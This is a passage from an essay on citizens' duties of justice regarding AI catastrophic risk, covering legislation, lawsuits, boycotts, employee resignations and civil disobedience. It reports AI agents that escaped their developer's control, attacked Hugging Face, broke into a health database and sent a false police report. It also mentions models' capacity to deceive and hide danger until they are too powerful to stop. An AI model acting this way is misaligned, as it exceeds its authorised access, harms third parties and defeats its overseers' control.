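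The definitions are a more serious problem. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some AI models already on sale might meet this definition, though most people use the word for something far more capable. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive people, which current models have. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs, so he probably does not intend to ban chatbots. But Rawls's account of the rule of law requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid, and that clarity matters a great deal when the penalty is 20 years in prison. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish specific tests and thresholds before anyone is prosecuted.

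### Going to court

Citizens can also ask judges to apply existing laws. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include using AI to build more capable AI and trying to create artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when that report appeared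 on 13 November.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use this law only if they have lost money or property, so a danger to everyone is not enough. The nonprofits say that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. The existing law fits the injustice poorly, since a complaint about human extinction must rest on the plaintiffs' own losses.

Suing is a good way to fulfil a duty of justice, because it uses a fair institution to restrain powerful companies. But a judge applying a law about business practices is badly placed to decide how much risk humanity should accept. Although she can stop a company, she cannot set up an inspectorate or consult countries such as Kenya. A temporary order would make more sense than a permanent one, because it would give a legislature time to decide. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four plaintiffs, had declined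 in September to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, saying a more measured approach was necessary. Joining the lawsuit may be consistent with that decision if the group wants a freeze now and a milder law later.

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his own case against OpenAI. This is public enforcement, since Bonta is an elected official acting for the people of the state. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

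Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him describing its answers to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the obstruction is in one way worse than the accidents, because OpenAI would be preventing a public body from learning how dangerous its systems are. The duty to support just institutions would apply directly to an employee who knew more than the company had disclosed.

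The state is relying on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, the same laws it could use against a leaking chemical plant. Such laws can make a company pay for a danger and remove it. But officials usually apply them after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for the worst AI accidents.

### The argument from international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states are already legally obliged to regulate the danger of extinction from AI. The argument begins with the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The declaration concerns the environment, but later treaties apply similar reasoning to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Small island states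 had made the case for precaution on climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Proof that AI threatens extinction could also come too late to prevent it.

The next step in the argument relies on the right to life. Human rights law mostly binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people from threats that companies create. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In one case about rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. If similar reasoning applies to AI, the American government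 owes Kenyans some protection from AI threats that American companies create.

Lawyers disagree about much of this. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of law. On a weaker reading, the principle permits states to take precautions but does not require them to. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk before holding that police should have protected a particular person. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that courts have since applied the right to life to less certain dangers, such as those from a waste site or a reservoir. This is a fairly convincing argument that states must investigate the danger from AI and supervise the companies, but a less convincing one that developers must prove a system safe before releasing it. The paper accepts that shifting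 the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support.

Enforcement is difficult even if the argument succeeds. The United States has ratified the treaty but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, and China has signed but not ratified it. A Kenyan accountant could still ask her government to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In 2019, law students from Pacific islands began campaigning for an opinion on climate change. Vanuatu took up the idea, the UN General Assembly put the question to the court, and in July 2025 the judges advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases. The opinion is not binding, but citizens of very small countries obtained it despite having little power.

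The right to life does not distinguish AI risk from natural hazards, since the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated that right by failing to protect a town from mudslides.

### A ban, a licence or few limits

An institution could meet all five conditions and still be either strict or permissive, so the duty of justice does not settle which policy citizens should support.

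A ban on superintelligence appeals most to people who think nobody can yet tell whether such a system would be safe. A licence is reliable only if the tests behind it are, and Anthropic's own checks failed to reveal how recklessly its models would behave. A regulator who relied on similar tests might unknowingly approve a catastrophic system. A ban requires less knowledge, because officials only have to measure a system's capabilities. It would also remove each company's excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway, at least for rivals in the same country.

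Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. But Trump also said that America was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, America could probably pause for a while and negotiate without losing its lead.

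Licensing has worked fairly well for aircraft and medicines. Regulators could approve slightly more powerful AI systems one at a time and learn from each, while doctors and scientists used the systems that passed. A licensing authority could also refuse every application, which would have the same effect as a ban for as long as the danger lasts. If researchers later found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the authority could start approving applications without waiting for Congress to repeal a law. The weakness of licensing is that officials would be under pressure to approve systems. To refuse a company that had spent $50 billion on a model, an official would need very strong evidence or a secure job.

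People who want few limits on AI often begin with the benefits that regulation would delay. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI will certainly bring substantial benefits, whereas experts disagree about whether it threatens our existence. Excessive caution can also kill people. After Germany began closing its nuclear power stations in 2011, fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and the economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

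Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that regulation would delay it by ten years. Ten million people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, regulation would save more lives than that, on average, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, or one in 800. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the reduction would have to exceed 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 5% could easily believe that good regulation would remove a third of it, which would be enough in either case. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could not accept the delay in either case, because even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

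Others think the danger from regulators outweighs the benefits of regulation. A department that could inspect every large computing centre and imprison people for building forbidden systems might punish companies that had criticised the president, or reserve the best AI for the army. The public would then face unchecked government power instead of unchecked corporate power. This is a good reason to insist on judicial review, published decisions and rules that bind the government's own AI projects, but not to leave the companies unchecked, unless a government is so corrupt that no safeguard would restrain it.

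The duty therefore most directly supports a licensing authority that can refuse licences and is itself subject to strong checks. On present evidence, such an authority should probably begin by refusing permission to build superintelligence. Citizens can accept that the duty supports this authority without agreeing that it should begin with that refusal.

### Disagreement and the duty of civility

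In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that reasonable people continue to disagree in good faith because of what he calls the burdens of judgement. The evidence on hard questions is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgement depends partly on the lives they have led. A cancer nurse who has watched patients die while waiting for better drugs may want only light regulation of AI, while her brother, who repairs hospital computers after cyberattacks, may want a ban. Both could fulfil the duty of justice by writing to their senator, even though they ask for conflicting policies.

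This tolerance covers people who want Congress to examine the danger and then let companies proceed, since they are asking for an accountable decision, but not people who want to keep Congress from ever examining it, since they are opposing the institution they have a duty to help create.

Rawls also gives the duty of civility a new meaning in this book. In *A Theory of Justice* it restrained disobedience, but here it is a moral duty to explain one's position on fundamental political questions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, and the law should not enforce it. Whether a company may put everyone's life in danger is surely a fundamental question. *Political Liberalism, Natural Duty of Justice and Moral Duty of Civility* argues that citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality fulfil the natural duty of justice by respecting these limits on public argument.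 This can be only part of the duty, because a person might argue civilly for years without helping to establish just institutions.

Rawls's duty of civility applies to both sides of the debate about AI. A campaigner may believe that only God should create minds, and an engineer may believe that humanity's destiny is to give way to more intelligent beings. Either may say so in public, but Rawls expects them to add, in due course, reasons that don't depend on their faith or vision. Such reasons include protecting life, ensuring fair opportunity and advancing medicine.

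Rawls also wants citizens to rely on the methods and conclusions of science on fundamental questions only when these "are not controversial". Every estimate of the risk from AI is controversial, so a campaigner who told voters that AI has a 25% chance of killing them, as if scientists had established the figure, would break this rule. So would a company that promised to cure cancer by 2035. But hardly anyone disputes that researchers disagree about the danger, or that AI systems have broken into real computers, and a campaigner can argue for regulation from those facts.

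Civility also requires sincerity. Suppose a campaigner wants a ban because she fears extinction, but finds that voters care more about data centres raising their electricity bills. She may talk about the bills if she thinks they are a good reason for the ban. If she thinks they are irrelevant and mentions them only because voters care about them, she is not giving her fellow citizens her real reasons for asking them to support the ban.

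## Refusing to work for, buy from or fund AI developers

Non-cooperation means refusing to support AI developers by working for them, owning their shares or buying their products. Someone who campaigns for an AI licensing law may still provide this support, for example by training more powerful models at work or paying $20 a month for a chatbot. People withhold it to avoid taking part in a wrong and to put pressure on those committing it, two reasons that are easy to confuse.

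### Clean hands and pressure

The American writer Henry David Thoreau acted mainly for the first reason. Brownlee (2023) recounts in *Expert Report*, a survey of civil disobedience for a Canadian court, that Thoreau refused for many years to pay his state's poll tax because of slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war against Mexico. In his 1849 essay *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience*, Thoreau argues that people need not devote themselves to ending even the most enormous wrong, but that each person must at least "wash his hands of it" and give it no practical support. He mocks neighbours who boast that they would refuse to march to Mexico but whose taxes pay for somebody else to go.

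Thoreau asks less of people than Rawls does. He says that petitioning the legislature is not his business, whereas Rawls's duty requires people to help build missing institutions. An AI engineer who resigned and spent the rest of her life fishing would satisfy Thoreau but not Rawls. Thoreau is stricter in another way, because his demand still holds when meeting it requires a large sacrifice. He argues that a man who has wrongly taken a plank from someone who is drowning must give it back, even if he will then drown. This demand fits Rawls's duty not to injure others better than his duty of justice.

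Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), explains why such a demand can bind people whose refusal would change nothing. He uses the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. So many aircraft took part that any one crew could have stayed at home without saving anybody. If each airman answered only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the destruction. Kutz holds each of them accountable because they all intentionally took part in the bombing. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that a person's degree of complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how central her contribution is and how much she knows.

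The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers have no power of their own. They depend on other people for labour, skills, money and obedience, and they lose power when those people stop cooperating. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the "consent theory of power". According to Sharp, refusal works in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. Rulers can deal with scattered individuals one by one, so people usually need to act together through unions, churches or similar bodies.

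Thoreau hoped that refusing to pay his tax would keep him from supporting slavery and also help end it. He predicted that if even one honest man in Massachusetts withdrew his support and went to jail for it, slavery in America would end. In July 1846 he spent a night in jail, but somebody paid the tax for him, so the state got its money. He had avoided contributing to slavery himself, but his refusal put no noticeable pressure on the government, and slavery lasted until 1865.

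The duty of justice supports non-cooperation with AI developers mostly as a way to put pressure on them, so a person is excused if she is nearly certain that too few others will join her. The duty to avoid complicity holds however few others join, but it applies only to people who are contributing to a wrong, and a nurse who has never used AI, for example, has almost no support to withdraw.

### Employees

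Researchers who make AI models more capable contribute the most. On 8 September 2026 one of them, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must develop the technology first.

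Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of this but stayed at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

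These statements matter for complicity. An engineer is complicit only if her company is doing something wrong, which is harder to establish than the state's failure to regulate it. If she honestly thinks the danger is negligible, she may be mistaken, but she is not knowingly helping to endanger anybody. An engineer who accepts Hubinger's figure and still works on making models more capable does not have this defence. A cook in the company canteen is easier to defend, because cooking lunch contributes much less directly to training a model.

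One resignation usually exerts little pressure, but Coxon's was unusual. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Sanders endorsed his concerns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Anthropic could easily manage without one researcher, so the effect came mainly from what Coxon said. Hubinger said something similar and kept his job, but people tend to believe a warning more when the speaker has given something up to make it.

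Staff have much more power when they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees jointly threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The company could not operate without them, and they had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Nothing comparable seems to have happened over catastrophic risk. The largest staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies in July and, according to Nolan, later passed 1,300. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They include company leaders such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and they did not promise to stop work, so the letter is advocacy rather than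 a refusal to work, though it is probably useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to staff concern, although OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

A conditional pledge would put more pressure on the companies. Each employee could promise to stop working on automated AI research if 500 colleagues promised the same and their company had not accepted independent inspection. A fair pledge would excuse employees who would risk far more than others. For example, if an engineer's American visa depends on her job and she loses that job, she might have only 60 days to find another employer or leave the country.

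Employees often reply that if they left, somebody else would do the same work. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will get it. Williams thought it still mattered that George himself would be doing the work, and a hired killer cannot excuse himself by saying that his client would otherwise have hired someone else. The reply is a stronger objection to resigning as a way to put pressure on a company, which loses little if it can quickly fill the vacancy. But the best AI researchers are scarce, and their replacements may be slower or less able. Coxon asks his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

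### Staying to make AI safer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because AI companies are unusually well placed to do some useful work, such as studying the most advanced models, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Even if it didn't, he argues, one employee's work could still have a better effect than the company's as a whole.

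Carlsmith admits that work can do good on balance and still be impermissible, but does not fully settle the question. It helps to ask what the work contributes to. A fire inspector who makes explosions less likely at a reckless chemical company is not taking part in its recklessness, but she is if she signs certificates that reassure the neighbours about a plant she knows to be dangerous.

It can be hard to tell which of these an AI safety researcher is doing. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that alignment techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, were arguably crucial to making AI products useful enough to sell. A researcher who makes a model more obedient may make it less dangerous but also help its developer earn the money to build the next one.

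Working for an AI developer can also create a financial conflict of interest. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares, since he could lose a huge sum if his own work suggested that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford both to leave and to see the shares fall, though he recognises that some risk of bias remains. Declining the shares would be a more convincing answer.

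Another critic said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for a treaty instead. Carlsmith supports international restraint, but thinks it mainly provides time in which somebody must learn to make AI safe. That is a good reason for some people to do safety research, but a weaker reason to do it at a developer, because universities and government institutes can do some of the same work. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people concerned about safety.

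He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Anyone who stays for the sake of safety faces a similar decision about when to leave. They would do well to write down in advance what would make them resign and give a copy to a friend outside the industry.

### Whistleblowing

A company also needs the silence of employees who know about a hidden danger, and they can refuse to keep it. Coxon described his colleagues' private fears, but his statement revealed no concealed accident or secret test result, so it was closer to a warning than to whistleblowing. Whistleblowing counts as resistance when it opposes an injustice, such as a company hiding a grave danger from the public or from the officials who ought to assess it. Reporting a manager's false expenses would not count, and neither would leaking a dangerous model,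 because that would spread the danger instead of exposing it.

This kind of resistance can be lawful, as when an engineer reports a hidden danger to a competent regulator. If officials ignore her, or a contract forbids her to speak, she may have to choose between meeting her legal obligations and protecting the people in danger. She can be effective alone, because a single document may be enough to start an investigation.

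Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can endanger the public without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger, if they report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. The protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it does not cover going to the press. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which extends to breaches of the AI Act, can also protect people who go public when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act.

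Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Carlsmith criticises Anthropic for secret agreements, since discontinued, that barred people from disparaging the company. A better institution would also give insiders someone useful to report to. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reports that industry insiders are demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence. Such a regime would need tips from employees because inspectors cannot look everywhere.

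### Suppliers and investors

AI developers depend heavily on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. On Sharp's theory, this gives it far more power over frontier AI than a million chatbot users have. ASML is less clearly complicit than a researcher, because the same machines make chips for phones and hospital equipment. A company that builds a data centre solely to train frontier models has a weaker excuse. A farmer who refuses to sell a field for the data centre may avoid complicity, but she will probably delay the project by only a few weeks.

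Investors contribute most when they give a developer new money, which pays for chips and salaries. In September 2026 the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Someone who thinks these companies are gravely endangering everyone has a good reason not to buy new shares from them. Selling existing shares to another investor takes no money from the company, though enough sales could lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money later.

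No large investor seems to have sold its shares in an AI developer because of catastrophic risk. Selling is difficult even for an investor with strict ethical rules, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions for a review, after the finance minister warned that the exclusions might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. The controversy was about the companies' business with Israel, but a fund that wanted to sell over AI risk would face the same pressure to keep its most valuable holdings.

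### Customers

The largest consumer boycott of an AI company so far is QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT. The boycotters' motives were mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes anger about political donations and about the American immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model. At that stage, organisers claimed just over 17,000 pledges. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported a claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put the figure at 2.5 million, compared with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

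These figures include people who only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. A reader of *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the campaign's counter apparently counted anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. *Raving Against the Machine* later said that more than four million people had been mobilised to cancel, which the counter could not show. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of its users. If one million of them had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, it would have lost $240 million a year, or less than 2% of its roughly $13 billion revenue in 2025.

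The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), a column supporting the campaign, argues that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could easily take part, which is only partly true. Brownlee describes how 40,000 people boycotted segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, for about a year, though many of them had to walk miles to work. The boycotters had power because the bus company depended on Black passengers for most of its fares. The courts also helped by ending segregation on the buses in a case that Black women had brought.

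The column also tells people to try an alternative to ChatGPT. Switching makes sense as a protest against OpenAI's politics, but it does little about AI risk if the alternative comes from another frontier developer. A boycott over risk would need a demand that every developer could meet, such as admitting independent inspectors. Its supporters would then have to avoid every developer that refused.

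A customer who pays for a chatbot contributes to the next model, but her contribution is so small that complicity gives her only a weak reason to stop. A doctor who uses the chatbot to find treatments for her patients may have a stronger reason to continue. Free users are a harder case, because they use the company's computing power but may also supply it with training data and impress its investors.

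### Job losses and a ban on AI research

Most people do not work for an AI company, but many could lose their jobs to AI. Sterri and Skjelbred propose that campaigners use the threat of job losses to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggest allowing AI accidents to happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to harm for such an uncertain gain. They also think accidents are unreliable warnings. A company can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI system may cause none until it is too powerful to stop. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since Coxon thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made agreements to slow down more likely.

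Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI replaced workers quickly, unions could form alliances with struggling small businesses and coordinate across borders better than a small elite of AI safety organisations could. If people lost their jobs gradually, they might blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments could calm them with small concessions. In the short run, campaigners might therefore have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. Once enough people were angry, the movement would demand a freeze on AI, which would "incidentally" protect humanity from extinction.

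Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that this could go badly wrong. Skilled people without work might help terrorists, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and unstable countries might go to war. AI might also become dangerous before it had replaced many workers. They reply that developers need profitable products to keep attracting investors, so widespread automation will probably come first. This argument is weaker if a company can use its most powerful systems internally, before selling them, to build better ones.

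The proposal is hardest to defend to the workers it would displace. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that firms may normally replace people with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But their plan is to freeze the technology before most of those benefits arrive, so those benefits cannot justify it. The plan would also need some campaigners to speed up automation while others rallied the workers it displaced, and Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could work without becoming publicly known. A duty to build just institutions can hardly require a scheme that campaigners must hide from the people it hurts.

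Unions can oppose job losses without appealing to a duty of justice or the risk of extinction. Suppose a truck driver who has never thought about extinction joins a strike for a ban on frontier AI research to keep his job. Rawls's duty concerns which institutions people support and help to create, and it does not require a particular motive. Similarly, someone who pays her taxes out of habit has still paid them. If the strike helps to establish an authority that can refuse permission for dangerous AI, the driver has done his part.

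But a movement about jobs may win protections for workers without restricting AI development. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI in writing scripts, but these limits did not restrict what AI companies could build. In 1960 dockworkers on the American Pacific coast accepted labour-saving machinery in return for guaranteed earnings and money for early retirement. A government could make a similar offer to workers whom AI replaces, and a movement that wanted only security might accept it and disband. Even a ban on using AI at work might not remove the danger because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, investors could keep funding research into more powerful systems while they waited for the ban to end.

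If the driver's union demands only redundancy pay, his picketing does not address unauthorised risk. He could begin to address it by asking the union to demand independent inspection of frontier AI as well.

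## Protest and civil disobedience

Strikers picket to tell passers-by what their strike is about. People with no job to walk out of can still protest in the street, usually without breaking any law. A few opponents of AI have gone further and blocked the doors of AI companies, and one woman has gone to jail for it.

### Lawful protest

On 20 October 2026 activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, which drew about two dozen people. If that turnout was typical, little more than a thousand people took part nationwide. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August. The group wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology, which is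 close to what the duty of justice requires people to seek. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", a complaint about the lack of authorisation. Another was about providing water for people instead of data centres, which has little to do with catastrophe.

Motives were just as mixed at a protest over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a software engineer worries most about the government's retaliation against Anthropic, while David Krueger, a computer scientist, warns that AI will kill everybody. Such an alliance draws more people, but a senator who sees the crowd cannot tell whether the protesters want a licensing authority or the end of a military contract.

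The size of a protest probably matters too. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending, and it rained on some of them. Rain keeps people at home but should not otherwise affect how a town votes a year and a half later, so the economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used it to estimate the rallies' effect. Places with dry weather had bigger rallies and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and a protest of two dozen may not have a similar effect.

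Spending an afternoon at a rally is a small burden for most people, so it falls within even the stricter version of Rawls's limit. The duty does not require anyone to attend, since a person who hates crowds can write to her legislator instead.

A hunger strike is also usually lawful, but the protester sacrifices far more. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a member of the protest group Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a reply because his body was beginning to shut down. A duty that limits how much people must sacrifice could not require this. A hunger strike also differs somewhat from ordinary persuasion, because it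 makes other people feel responsible for whether the striker lives, and that pressure would be just as strong if he were wrong about AI.

### Rawls's conditions

*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed about 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation. The students presumably did not object to trespass law itself. Rawls's account of civil disobedience allows for this, since protesters may break a traffic or trespass law to protest against something else. AI protesters who commit civil disobedience have little choice but to break some other law, because the injustice they complain of is largely the absence of a law.

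Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech. Protesters address the majority's sense of justice, so they act openly, give fair notice and do not use violence. They may warn people but not threaten them. They also accept the legal consequences, which helps convince others that they are sincere and respect the law in general. He sets three conditions for such protest and treats them as presumptions with exceptions.

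#### A clear injustice

Rawls thinks civil disobedience should address "substantial and clear" wrongs, mainly violations of equal liberty, such as denying a minority the vote, and blatant violations of equal opportunity. Anyone can see these in a society's laws and customs without studying their effects. Judging economic policies takes statistics, speculative theory and "plain hunch", so he thinks people should normally leave tax laws to ordinary politics.

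Disputes over forecasts of AI catastrophe look much more like disputes over tax policy than disputes over segregation. Someone who blocks a road because she believes AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 is relying on an estimate that many well-informed people reject. Her fellow citizens could have an excellent sense of justice and still see no injustice, because they disagree with her about how likely the catastrophe is.

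The missing authorisation is easier to see because it takes no forecast to establish that American companies can release frontier models without public approval. Recent accidents also help show that the danger is serious enough to require that approval. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the nonprofits' lawsuit against the AI companies, alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their systems, although they don't show that extinction is likely.

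A disputed forecast cannot by itself be a clear injustice, but a state's refusal to make anyone accountable for examining it comes fairly close. That refusal is less clearly unjust than segregation, because it takes some argument to show that a legislature's inaction is not a decision. Rawls's first condition therefore favours protesters who demand an accountable decision over those who, like Stop AI, demand a permanent ban.

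#### Failed appeals

Protesters should also have tried ordinary politics in good faith and failed, though they need not have tried everything. Rawls says it is enough that the majority has proved "immovable or apathetic".

Legal and political efforts to address AI risk may prove inadequate, but they have not yet failed. In early 2025, campaigners in California had some reason to think their appeals had failed, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September. That bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. But Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Since then, New York and Illinois have passed laws, two members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence, and California's attorney general has sued OpenAI.

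The polls make the condition even harder to meet. Most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly, so the majority is hardly immovable. Campaigners need people to base their votes on the issue, and an election is a good time to ask them to do so.

Rawls makes an exception for extreme cases, in which people need not try legal means first. In KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who belongs to Stop AI, says the group believes there is a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. If she is right, waiting for a lawsuit to reach trial could be fatal. But Rawls's own example is a legislature that bans the religion of a weak minority, which anybody can recognise as an outrage, while the case for excepting Stop AI depends entirely on the estimate of one to three years.

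#### Restraint between groups

Rawls's last condition arises because, if one group may break the law, so may every other group that has suffered a similar injustice for as long and has appealed in vain. If they all broke the law at once, they could damage the just constitution that each has a duty to support, and the public would stop listening. Rawls suggests that the groups agree to limit the total amount of disobedience.

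San Francisco has several groups that might claim a right to civil disobedience. David (2026) reported in *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years* that protesters who blocked the bridge over the war in Gaza got 30 days in jail. An AI protester may feel that her cause comes before theirs, because nobody will be left to care about Gaza if humanity dies out. Rawls warns that every injured group is tempted to think its claim is at least as strong as anyone else's, and advises groups to presume that their claims are equal. At present the AI groups are so small that this condition hardly restrains them.

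Even when all three conditions hold, people have only a right to disobey, and Rawls leaves it to them to decide whether using it would be wise. A criminal record and a week in jail are more than a "little cost", so the duty he describes to help build just institutions would seldom require anyone to break the law.

### Dworkin on nuclear protest

In the early 1980s NATO prepared to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and thousands of protesters blockaded military bases. Ronald Dworkin discussed these protests in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, an essay in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He wanted principles that people could share while disagreeing about the missiles, so he asked what kind of conviction leads someone to break the law, and what that conviction would justify if she sincerely held it.

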